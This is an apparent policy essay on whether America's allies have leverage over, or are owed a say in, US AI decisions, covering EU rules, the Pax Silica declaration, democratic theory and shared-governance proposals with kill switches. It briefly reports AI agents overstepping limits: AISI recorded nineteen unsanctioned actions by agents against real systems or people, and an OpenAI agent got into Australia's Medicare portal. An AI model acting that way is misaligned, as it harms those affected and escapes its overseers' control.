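European rules might still change what American agencies use, if developers change the model itself to satisfy Brussels. Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute about this. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can comply cheaply by selling the same model everywhere and giving its European customers more paperwork. The EU's earlier law on personal data had more effect abroad because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored the data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose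 models apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would cost too much. If Iradukunda is right, a European rule could make the model the Pentagon buys somewhat safer, but it wouldn't limit what the Pentagon does with it.

The EU would also have to be willing to use these powers. In December 2025 the American trade representative named European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that might face restrictions because of EU rules on American technology firms. EU membership probably helped protect Spain from Trump's trade threats, but a dispute over the AI Act would involve the whole bloc from the start. The Armenian news site Mitk reported in November 2026 that 16 of the 27 members had still not properly appointed a national authority to enforce the Act, more than a year after the deadline. This delay doesn't suggest that governments are eager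 for a dispute, though it doesn't block the Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself.

Britain's main asset is the testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI), who find things that developers want to know about. During ten evaluation runs, AISI recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. If Britain stopped sharing its findings, American companies would lose a very good tester, but they and American agencies could do much of the work themselves. AISI's influence comes from being useful, so it would lose some of that influence immediately, along with its access to new models and, soon, its expertise.

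### What home-grown models are for

The United States doesn't need a Dutch or Korean model, so an ally gains little by withholding one. Such a model matters for the third test. When Washington cut off foreign users in June, a country with a decent model of its own could have kept its hospitals and tax offices running, and it could take a harder line on other issues as a result.

Few allies are close to matching the United States in AI. According to South Korean government figures reported by Brookings, the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans to train models for robots and factories on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export law. The EU is trying to raise about 30 billion euros for seven large computing centres, while five American companies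 expect to invest more than 700 billion dollars in 2026, much of it in AI. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, put the investment needed for "tech sovereignty" at 500 billion euros or more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. ASML, which gives Europe its strongest chokepoint, does help fund Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, and owns about 11 per cent of it.

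Data centres alone would not make allies independent of the United States. The widely read scenario *Europe 2031* argues that Europe should build many more of them on its own soil to preserve its autonomy. In a response also titled *Europe 2031*, Weiler (2026) objects that this argument rests on unstated assumptions. One of them must be that the chips and models in those data centres would keep working even if Washington wanted them to stop. A Chinese model that anyone can download for free would be a more reliable fallback in that respect, though most allied defence ministries would not welcome it.

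China can also offer the United States warnings about powerful Chinese AI systems in exchange for warnings about American ones, which an ally with no such systems can't do. VOA cites Reuters reports that in September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. It wasn't yet working in November.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

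The American government has been organising its suppliers since December 2025 through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries signed its founding declaration, which AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* describes as non-binding. The Netherlands and the EU joined in June 2026, and by September Brookings counted 24 signatories. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts Taiwan, and lists complaints that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada.

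On 15 November the United States signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Qatar and the Emirates are not democracies, so the coalition Washington has built is more a group of suppliers and investors than a democratic bloc.

In the full text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agree on broad descriptions of the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" behind AI, and affirm that protecting them is a shared endeavour. They want to reduce excessive dependence by diversifying their supply chains among trusted partners. They also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on subjects from supply chains to security. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco*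 (2026), officials discussed what these groups might achieve over the following six months.

In return the signatories get seats in the working groups and perhaps some investment. They recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the declaration does not guarantee any of them American chips or models, so Washington could repeat the June cut-off without breaking it. It also gives them no say over how American companies train or release AI, or how American agencies use it. The signatories are to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so the United States still sets its own. Australia signed less than two months after its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare portal, but the text contains no duty to report such incidents.

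The working groups could give allies a place to be consulted, but Washington may mostly use them to advise the allies. One of the proposed groups would deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* reports that the EU feared such a group would be used to press it to weaken its AI rules. The fear was reasonable, because in June 35 signatories of a related American statement had already committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Diversifying supply chains could also reduce allies' leverage. It would make all of them less dependent on China, but if Japan and South Korea could each make what the other makes, Washington would not need both.

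European governments did win a concession in the negotiations before the signing. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the Commission wanted a note explaining that the EU meant "artificial intelligence", the term defined in its law. The final text has a footnote saying so "for some participants". Several governments had also asked for objective criteria for which technologies count as sensitive, because vague terms would leave Washington free to introduce restrictions and ask them to follow. The published definitions are still very broad.

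The EU did not sign on the day. Anews cites a *Financial Times* report that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the following week. They don't seem to have done so by early December. The South Korean broadcaster SBS still described it as a ten-country declaration when it reported on a briefing by Helberg on 1 December, and so did Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) two days later. The Europeans may get clearer terms by holding back, though the declaration promises so little that neither side loses much if they don't sign.

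### Whether middle powers can bargain together

An ally that withholds supplies on its own can expect the United States to punish it and buy from someone else. If several allies acted together, the United States would have fewer alternative suppliers and more countries to punish. Europe, Japan and South Korea together supply lithography machines, optics, silicon, chemicals and memory, and American companies would need years to replace all of these.

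Brookings argues for such a group of "middle powers", with the limited aim of stopping dependence from becoming "subordination". Members would share the cost of large training runs and computing centres, and their governments would promise to buy from each other's companies for hospitals, railways and electricity grids. These promises would give the companies reliable customers while they built alternatives to American and Chinese systems. The report advises against using the group's chip supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. The plan would therefore help allies live more safely with American decisions, but an ally that wanted a share in those decisions would have to go further than Brookings recommends.

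Washington might object even to this. Brookings expects that it could attach conditions to chip exports and cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on chips, or use its security guarantees to discourage countries from joining. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement that they couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the draft didn't name China, and the wording could cover a club of allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether the letter would be sent. According to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, Helberg has also criticised "digital sovereignty" as an idea that leads countries to pay for inefficient copies of what already exists. He has a point about efficiency,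 but a spare model is meant to be a copy.

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, doubts the whole approach. As Schwab and colleagues summarize his argument, the AI Act has faltered, enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and no international agreement can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI as a strategic necessity. He argues that Europe could once regulate foreign technology companies because few people in Washington were paying attention, but now they are. He thinks that trying to restrain frontier developers from outside never helped much and now does harm, and that pursuing sovereignty leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery". He thinks they should instead govern how people use AI within their own borders.

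The events of 2026 mostly support Leicht on regulation. The Commission spent weeks asking for access to Mythos, and American allies signed a declaration that gave them no say. His argument is weaker on supplies, because the Dutch could refuse an export licence without Washington's agreement. It would still apply there if allied governments never dared to use this leverage, and so far they haven't used it. Schwab and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that countries acting alone can't write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but can build the testing and reporting systems a treaty would need. They also cite a Chatham House argument that real coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

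Acting together is also difficult because each member of the group would be tempted to let the others take the risk. Britain let American bombers use its runways after Spain had refused, and a Korean memory company would likewise find it hard to turn down American orders just because ASML had stopped deliveries. Even EU members, which share a parliament and a trade policy, split over joining Pax Silica, with France opposed at first while the rest went along with Washington. A group that included Japan and South Korea would have no shared parliament or trade policy.

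### If the American lead grows

For the next few years, a growing American lead would probably make the United States need more from its allies. Larger models need more computing power, and the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending buy chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Delay also does more damage in a race. If Washington believes that being six months ahead of China matters enormously, it has reason to listen to a supplier who can cause a six-month delay.

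The United States may come to need allied suppliers less. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Micron is expanding in Idaho and New York, and American start-ups are working on new light sources for lithography. Very capable AI might speed up the search for other materials and designs. It would speed up construction much less, since somebody still has to build the factory and get thousands of parts to work together. The United States could therefore take many years to replace ASML, even if AI gave it a perfect understanding of ASML's machines.

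Allies could become more dependent on American AI much sooner. If Dutch banks, hospitals and soldiers come to rely on American models for most of their work, losing those models would hurt far more than it did in June 2026. The Dutch would then be less able to withhold ASML's machines, even if the United States needed them as much as ever.

Britain was in a similar position when it gave up its veto over the atomic bomb in January 1948. Under a wartime partnership it had a claim to half of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, then the main source for American weapons, and the Americans wanted all of it. Britain also badly needed American economic aid, which senators hostile to the veto could obstruct. It gave up the veto and let the United States have the entire Congolese supply for two years in exchange for technical information on a limited list of subjects, but received less information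 than it had hoped for. By the end of the 1950s the United States was mining so much uranium at home that it no longer needed Britain's share of foreign uranium.

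## Whether allied citizens are owed a say

An ally may be owed a say even if it has nothing to bargain with. Even after Britain's uranium stopped mattering to the United States, the Soviet Union would probably have bombed Britain in any nuclear war the Americans fought from British airfields. Democracies normally give someone who owns nothing the same vote as someone who owns a factory, rather than giving people a say in proportion to what they can withhold.

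### The argument for the bloc

Amodei and Aschenbrenner defend an American-led lead mostly by its results, such as safety and the defeat of autocracies. But calling the lead "democratic" also suggests that it is legitimate, meaning that those who hold the power have a right to use it. Written out, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. Power is legitimate when the people under it control it.
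2. The United States is a democracy, so its people control how it uses its power.
3. America's allies are democracies too.
4. So if the United States and its allies hold a lead in AI, the lead is under democratic control and therefore legitimate.

Most supporters of democracy would accept the first premise. The second is questionable, since companies make many of the decisions and agencies keep others secret. But even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises establish that Americans control the American government and Danes control the Danish one, but not that Danes control the American government, which would be using the AI. Calling the two countries a "bloc" obscures this by treating their electorates as one.

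Allied citizens don't get a say over an American AI advantage just because their countries and the United States are all democracies, even if it affects them. Similarly, if one housing cooperative puts a noisy boiler against the wall it shares with another, the residents next door don't get a vote on it just because both cooperatives elect their boards.

The argument could be repaired if the bloc made its decisions jointly, which it doesn't do now. It could also be repaired by showing that Danes aren't "under" American power in the sense that matters, so that control by Americans would be enough.

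The simplest defence of that second repair is that democracy is for members. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), the political philosopher Robert Goodin calls this the communitarian view, on which history or sentiment settles who belongs to a people, and democracy is only about how that people makes its decisions. He rejects it because it would have left women and African Americans with no democratic objection to their exclusion from voting. The comparison is a little unfair, since Danes, unlike those groups, have another government to vote for. But it shows that a country can't justify its list of voters merely by pointing to the list. Voting on the list doesn't help either, because somebody must first decide who may take part.

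### Three accounts of who is owed a say

Goodin argues that everyone whose interests are at stake should have a vote. *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights* (Angell, 2019) quotes his 2007 version, which gives voting rights to "all interests possibly affected by any possible decision under any possible agenda". Goodin includes every possible decision because nobody can tell whom a decision will affect before knowing what the decision is, and that depends on who votes.

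Almost any American decision could affect almost anybody, so Goodin accepts that the ideal electorate is the whole world. He concedes that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about strangers. Under this principle, Danes would vote on American AI, but so would Russians. Americans would also get a vote on allied decisions, such as whether the Dutch government lets ASML export its machines.

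In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, the philosopher Arash Abizadeh (2008) uses a narrower test. He argues that a state's coercive power must be "democratically justified to all those over whom it is exercised", whether or not they are citizens. Coercion here includes force and the threat of it. An American tax cut that reduces a Danish exporter's sales doesn't coerce him, but an American border guard who would stop him by force does, so under this test he is owed a part in making the border rules.

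Abizadeh uses "justified" to mean that the people concerned must have a real opportunity to take part, on free and equal terms. An explanation they would accept if they heard it isn't enough. Laws can be perfectly just and still lack democratic legitimacy if they are "simply the edicts of an enlightened autocrat". He leaves open whether people take part directly or through representatives. He also allows one country to decide alone, provided a process that includes the foreigners has delegated the decision to it.

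It is hard to say exactly who is subject to a state's power. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) look for the most credible account of being subject to a law and find that even that account has problems.

Philip Pettit, another political philosopher, starts from freedom. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, he writes that another agent dominates you in a choice if it can intentionally interfere "without your permission or control". Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or lying about it. An agent with this power dominates you even if it never interferes. A benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects well from each other, but it would still dominate them, because they would depend on its good will.

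Pettit applies this to whole peoples. If an outside power can bend a state to its wishes, the state's citizens no longer fully control it, however fair their elections are. He assumes that separate states will remain, and his remedy is international rules that protect a set of choices every people can enjoy at the same time, not a vote in the outsider's elections. His test is whether governments can speak frankly to each other, without any of them having to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant".

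### The principles applied to three allies

| What happens to the ally | All affected interests | Coercion | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American AI system defends its networks | Its citizens are owed a vote | Little claim | Depends on whether it could manage without the system |
| American hackers enter its networks without notice | Its citizens are owed a vote | Some claim if they disrupt something, unclear if they only pass through | Strong claim |
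| Washington denies it a model that others have | Its citizens are owed a vote | Usually none | Weak at first, stronger once it depends on such models |

Suppose Denmark invites an American AI system to defend its hospitals and power grid. The system must decide within seconds which connections to cut, and a mistake could take a hospital offline, so Danish interests are at stake. But nobody is threatening the Danes, and their government asked for the system, so under Abizadeh's test they have only a weak claim to a say.

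Pettit's account gives allied citizens a stronger claim. If the United States can switch the system off whenever it likes, and Denmark would need a year to replace it, Washington can attach a penalty to Danish choices. If Denmark refused to discuss Greenland, for example, it might lose its hospitals' defences. Denmark would have to keep this power in mind even under a friendly president who would never use it. A contract with a long notice period, or a Danish backup, would remove much of the problem without giving Danes a vote in America.

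The imagined attack through Amsterdam is a harder case for Abizadeh's argument. Secrecy doesn't excuse the Americans. Replying to a critic in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) explains that a threat works only if the person hears it, but a secret order authorising force against someone subjects him to coercion as much as a published law would.

It is hard to say whether hacking counts as force. Abizadeh defines physical force as acting on a person's body or restricting the space in which it can move, and a hacker in Maryland does neither. He acknowledges that coercion can take other forms but doesn't list them. An operation that locked Dutch doctors out of their computers would probably count as coercion, since it directly takes options away from them, but one that only passed some traffic through a rented server probably wouldn't.

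On Pettit's account, it hardly matters which of these the hackers do, because they can interfere secretly in Dutch networks and the Dutch can neither stop them nor make them answer for it. But this standard may be too broad. Russia and China can break into Dutch networks too, and a capable Dutch agency could break into somebody else's, so domination would be nearly everywhere. Pettit could reply that domination comes in degrees, and that the aim is to make interference difficult and risky. Better defences would help, as would a rule that the United States had good reason to obey.

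The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models is the nearest real example of an ally denied a model. Goodin would give a vote to everyone the order affected. Angell's principle gives people a say only if a decision will actually affect their freely chosen life plans, or stop them from forming or revising such plans. A Danish biologist who had built her research around Fable might qualify, but someone who used it for recipes would not.

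The order did not coerce either of them. It threatened Anthropic, and refusing to sell something to a foreigner isn't normally a use of force against her. Abizadeh's principle applies better to the American export rules that cover Dutch machines, since those rules threaten Dutch managers with penalties and Dutch citizens had no part in making them.

For Pettit, how dominated an ally is depends largely on whether it already relies on the model. Washington can threaten to withdraw the model from a country that depends on it, while a country that never had it can carry on as before. An ally with full access may therefore be more dominated than one Washington has always denied access.

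Only Goodin's principle easily covers accidents. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, affected Australians, but nobody was using political power over them or deliberately interfering with them.

Of the three, Pettit's principle separates these cases best. Goodin's gives the same answer every time, and can distinguish strong claims from weak ones only if some votes count for more than others. One scheme that Angell and Huseby discuss would weight votes by how much a decision affects each person. On the Amsterdam attack, the vote of a patient whose records were on the servers would then count for more than that of a farmer in Iowa. Abizadeh's principle is more precise, but it misses the great deal of harm that AI can do without anyone using force. If Pettit is right, allied citizens are mainly owed limits on what the United States can do to them, enforceable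 by their own governments, rather than a vote for president.

### Consent by treaty

One reply is that the allies agreed to this arrangement. Denmark joined NATO with its parliament's approval in 1949, and under the treaty any member can now leave a year after giving notice. France left the military command in 1966 and suffered little for it. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, an essay against Abizadeh, argues that coercion needs democratic approval only from people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. On that view, an ally that joined freely and can leave is owed no vote. Pettit also distinguishes constraints that a people accepts in a treaty from those an outsider imposes. A treaty that openly left decisions about AI to Washington might partly satisfy even Abizadeh, since it would resemble the delegation he allows.

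The reply works for whatever the treaties cover. Danes can't complain that nobody asked them about American troops in Greenland, because their government agreed to the troops' presence in 1951. But the NATO treaty commits its members to help defend one another and to consult when one of them feels threatened. It doesn't allow the United States to enter other members' networks or cut them off from American AI models. If a government has agreed to such things in secret, its voters have hardly consented.

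The right to leave is also of limited use. Denmark could give up American protection by leaving NATO, but it would still be exposed to American power. American hackers could reach a server in Copenhagen as easily as before, and American export rules would still apply to Danish goods. Leaving would probably make both problems worse, since the United States would have less reason to be careful.

### A like-minded protector

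Danes may not need a say, because the United States already wants what they want. Both countries want working hospitals and fewer ransomware gangs, and neither wants to live under an autocracy. American officials also share many Danish assumptions about courts, elections and a free press. Kennedy was genuinely worried about Berlin in 1962, and a president who felt the same way about Copenhagen might protect Danes better than a quarrelsome committee of allies would.

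This is a good reason to expect decent decisions most of the time. But it amounts to saying that Danes would accept the decisions if asked, and Abizadeh thinks an enlightened autocrat could give the same kind of justification.

Goodin discusses guardians, who represent the interests of people who can't vote for themselves, such as young children. A good guardian must know what those interests are and be willing to act on them even when his own differ. American officials may know fairly well what Danes need, but they are less reliably willing to act on it, as the tariffs over Greenland showed. Goodin also regards guardianship as second best, for people who cannot speak for themselves, and Danes can speak for themselves and have a government to represent them. Nor can Danes vote in American elections, which could replace a like-minded government with a much less like-minded one.

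One can make the reply stronger by dropping the claim about shared values and arguing that people can be owed protection without being owed a vote, just as a swimmer has no right to elect the lifeguard who saves her. Americans pay for their armed forces and risk their lives in them, so they could reasonably object if people who did neither helped to command those forces. *Defining the demos* supports a similar division of rights. It argues that democratic theorists should ask what a group may permissibly do and worry less about whom its decisions affect. A people, like an individual, may run its own affairs as long as it doesn't injure others.

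That seems right about the defence of the United States itself, and it is probably the best reason for not giving Danes a vote in American elections. It doesn't cover an attack that runs through Amsterdam for American purposes, because helping someone doesn't entitle you to use what belongs to them. Somebody also has to judge when a country has crossed a limit. If the United States alone decides whether it has injured the Dutch, the Dutch must still rely on its good will. They would need at least a right to know about the operation and somewhere to take a complaint.

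### The autocratic alternative

Many people find the reply about autocracies the most persuasive. Suppose either the United States or China will soon hold a decisive lead in AI. If China wins, neither Danes nor Americans will have a say. Consulting thirty governments might cause a delay long enough to lose the race, and a say over the losing side's AI would be worth very little. The United States also has newspapers that publish leaks and a Senate that reported on the CIA's torture of prisoners. Danes benefit from both without controlling them.

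If those are the only two outcomes, Danes should prefer an American lead and be willing to give up some say to get it, but there may be others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States might lose a race, that racing could start a war, and that both sides could lose control of what they build. They see no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to put safety first, both alone and in cooperation with others. They could be wrong about China, whose intentions are hard to read. If they are right, an American push to win might create the race that was supposed to justify it to allies.

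Even if they are wrong, the reply shows only that an American lead would be better than a Chinese one. That doesn't make the United States accountable to Danes. A government is accountable to people who can demand an explanation and act on a bad one, usually by voting the government out. People in a colony might sensibly prefer their present rulers to a crueller neighbouring empire and still have no way to remove them.

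The reply would also justify cancelling American elections, since it treats the danger of a worse ruler as reason enough to hold power over people without their consent. The United States held a presidential election in 1944, during a world war, and few Americans would accept rivalry with China as a reason to skip one. They think it matters that they can remove their leaders, even when the alternative abroad is much worse. Danes can't claim a vote in American elections, but they can likewise argue that a foreign threat doesn't settle whether they are owed a say.

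Giving allies a say would not always slow the United States down in an AI race. For example, promising Denmark six months' notice before switching off its hospitals' defences would hardly delay anyone's research.

### People outside the alliance

NATO's members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand together have roughly a seventh of the world's population, including the United States. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that Amodei's June essay treats the developing world only as a recipient of benefits. An engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, and many poorer countries have weak health systems and weak cyber defences. Ryan argues that rules are legitimate only if the people expected to follow them helped write them, and that democracies weaken their own claim to authority when they shut others out.

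None of the three principles gives allies special standing. A Kenyan hospital that depends on an American model can lose access as suddenly as a Danish one can. Under Abizadeh's test, the Yemeni family who lost two relatives to an American drone had a much stronger claim than almost any Dane, because the United States used lethal force against them. The alliance gives Danes channels for pressing a claim, and perhaps some promises to rely on, but it doesn't make their underlying claim stronger than a Yemeni's.

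Pettit's account seems to favour democracies, because an outside power can take control of a state from its citizens only if they had it to begin with. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges the view that only representative states can object to domination by others. If only representative states could object, people outside the bloc who have a bad government at home would also lose their protection against powerful governments abroad.

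Giving allies a say might still be a reasonable start. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, notes that universal suffrage came very late in the history of democracy within countries. Earlier steps included limits on a ruler's arbitrary power and ways of holding him to account. Few people benefited directly at first, but others could later demand the same treatment. Similarly, if Denmark won a right to notice before the United States cut off its access to a model, Kenya could ask for the same right.

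How an allied say affects people outside the alliance depends on what the allies get. A Dutch veto over attacks through Dutch servers takes nothing from people in Yemen and might occasionally protect someone there. If the allies instead shared control of the AI, Yemenis would face thirty governments they can't vote for instead of one.

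## Arrangements that would give allies a vote

Researchers have proposed several ways for the United States and its allies to build the most capable AI together. In some, allies would only advise, while in others four or five allies could block an American decision.

### An American project with allied partners

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the AI companies would run the largest training runs together. Belfield gives three reasons for Washington to include allies. They could share a cost that may reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They have things the project needs, such as chipmaking machines, researchers and cheap electricity. And a project accountable to several governments is less likely to take a reckless risk or help somebody undermine democracy at home.

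He considers giving the allies votes but doubts that it would happen. Decisions could require unanimous agreement, each country could have one vote, or votes could be weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks each option risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the American government to make the decisions itself and to notify or consult its partners. He compares this to the F-35 programme, in which allies have limited access to the aircraft and the United States comes first.

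Allies would still have what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. They could negotiate terms before joining, object later and leave if Washington ignored them, so Belfield expects the United States to act in ways that most of them could more or less accept. These options would constrain Washington while the project still needed Dutch machines and Japanese money. But the computing clusters would be in the United States, under American guard, and an ally that quit after training would leave the finished model behind.

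Belfield also thinks that a joint project would frighten China less, because the United States could hardly persuade its allies in secret to join a surprise attack. But under the decision-making he expects, the United States could attack without persuading its allies, as long as it kept the plan secret from them.

### A planning group for AI

A body modelled on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group would give allies a firmer right to be consulted. An agreement could list the decisions the United States must bring to the group, such as releasing a model that is unusually good at hacking or running an operation through a member's networks. Allied officials with security clearances would see the test results first. If a decision was too urgent to discuss, the United States would have to report on it afterwards.

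Like its nuclear counterpart, the group would probably have most effect on general rules, and the president could still overrule it. The AI companies would also need to attend, since they choose most release dates. A Dutch minister could at least tell parliament which subjects the group had discussed, and parliament could complain if the United States had left out a subject.

### Votes on the Intelsat model

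Intelsat was the international organisation that owned the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, presents it as a precedent for sharing control of AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work.) In the early 1960s the United States could have built the satellite system alone. It committed to a joint system before consulting any other country, because it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and goodwill in poorer countries. It also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

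The members signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Its text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives each member a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61 of the 100 votes. (Forethought gives 60.1, but the annex lists 61.0.) Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2 each. Ten smaller members shared the remaining 5.7. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up, cast the American votes and managed the system.

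Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win them alone, provided that members with another 8.5 votes attended to make a quorum. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and launches, needed support from members who together held at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, or 73.5 in all.

To approve a budget, the United States needed 12.5 of the 39 votes that the others held. Britain alone didn't have enough, and neither did France and West Germany together, with 12.2, but Britain and France together had 14.5. To block the budget, opponents needed more than 26.5 of the 39 votes. Britain, France, West Germany and Canada had 24.35 between them, and Australia could bring them to 27.1, which was enough. No group of fewer than five could block it.

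But the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes if sixty days passed without a decision on the choice of the first global satellites, or on the budgets, contracts and launches needed for them. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with their support the United States could go ahead even if every European member objected. This was probably deliberate, since Forethought reports that the Americans had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to the Europeans.

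The Netherlands had one vote, and a seat on the committee required 1.5, so it had to share a representative with another small member, such as Belgium. Dutch voters therefore had little say, because their government's one vote mattered only when the other supporters of an important decision were short by one vote or less.

If the American share were 40 votes, the 1964 rules stayed the same, and the other members divided the remaining 60 votes in the same proportions as before, Britain would have 12.9 votes.

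| | United States has 61 votes | United States has 40 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Can it pass an ordinary decision alone? | Yes | No |
| Can it block an ordinary decision alone? | Yes | No |
| Votes needed for an important decision | 73.5 | 52.5 |
| Can it pass an important decision alone? | No | No |
| Can it block an important decision alone? | Yes, the others have only 39 | No, the others have 60 |
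| Fewest members whose support it needs | Two | One (Britain) |
| Fewest members that can block it | Five | Seven |

With 40 votes, the United States loses its veto, and the others can pass an important decision without it. But they also find it harder to block an American proposal, because the United States still needs only 12.5 extra votes and the other members now hold 60. If the rule had fixed the requirement at 73.5 votes, Britain, France and West Germany together could have blocked the proposal, and the United States would have kept its veto. An ally that negotiates a larger share without checking the majority rule could end up less able to block proposals.

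According to Forethought, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The Americans may have adjusted their proposals to win votes, or the other members may have seen little point in opposing a country with 61 per cent of the vote. The votes also covered only a commercial network, and armed forces built separate satellites for secret traffic. If an AI project followed that example, allies could vote on the model that businesses used but not on a separate one held by the NSA.

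### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought applied the model to AI in January 2026, in a note that its author describes as work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The nine founders of the proposed AI project would be the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. The rest would go to countries that joined later or agreed to stop training frontier models, and to companies, which would have no vote.

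The United States could pass most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the model, whether to deploy it, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five others, and any four founders could block a major decision. The Netherlands would count as much as the United States among the founders, far more weight than it ever had in Intelsat. The United States could also block any major decision by itself, because the others would hold at most 48 per cent of the votes.

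The allies' say would depend heavily on what counts as deployment. If the founders voted only on whether to put a model into service, then once they approved one, American hackers could use it to attack through the servers in Amsterdam without another vote. The Dutch would be unable to veto the attack even though they shared control of the model.

### Worldwide bodies and pressure from outside

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. The ban would prevent the United States from developing a separate model that allies had no vote over, as it could under a smaller project. But a worldwide ban would need China's participation, so allies would share control with Beijing as well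 as Washington. The proposal does not address whether governments could be persuaded to agree to it.

A worldwide agreement could leave allies with less say than they have now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt to the development of AI much smarter than people. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the halt. Other states with great power or particular leverage over AI might join later. The Netherlands could point to ASML, but Denmark would have a weaker case. Danes might still benefit greatly if the halt prevented a catastrophe, just as Turks benefited when Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided a war.

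The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would give smaller countries more power. An international organisation would gather most of the world's computing power for frontier AI at a few remote sites. Members could vote for a pause even if the organisation's executive objected, and a minority of perhaps 30 per cent, or three of ten equal members, could switch the computers off from a distance. As a last resort, a single country could attack the sites with missiles, which is one reason the sites would be remote.

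The strategy relies on pressure to get the United States and China to join. France, Britain and other European countries would announce, in deliberately vague terms, which kinds of AI development they would treat as a threat to their survival. If a leading country went ahead anyway, the European countries would start with trade restrictions and could move on to cyberattacks, sabotage and finally missile strikes on data centres. The proposal describes this as a warning paired with an offer of cooperation. It also says that France would probably act only late, and that the approach might not do more good than harm.

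That doubt seems justified. The US government would find it hard to believe that France would bomb Virginia, and if it did believe this, the alliance might collapse before allies gained a vote. Most allies also have no missiles that could reach an American data centre, so a country like Denmark would depend on French decisions as well as American ones. The milder steps are more plausible. European governments could agree on a list of developments they would oppose, and restrict access to their markets in response.

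### Keeping a copied model under shared control

A vote over a satellite was fairly easy to enforce because the satellite was one object in orbit and was of little use without ground stations in the members' countries. But a government with a usable copy of an AI model can run it where the other voters can't reach it.

Forethought's plan would put half of the project's data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. This could work well during training if the run needed machines in several countries. Once the model was finished, the American data centres could hold a complete copy, and the switches there would work only until somebody disconnected them. The switches would also have to match the voting rules. If any one leader could use them, New Zealand could shut down a project that the other eight founders had approved. Requiring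 four founders to use them would give the same power as the vote.

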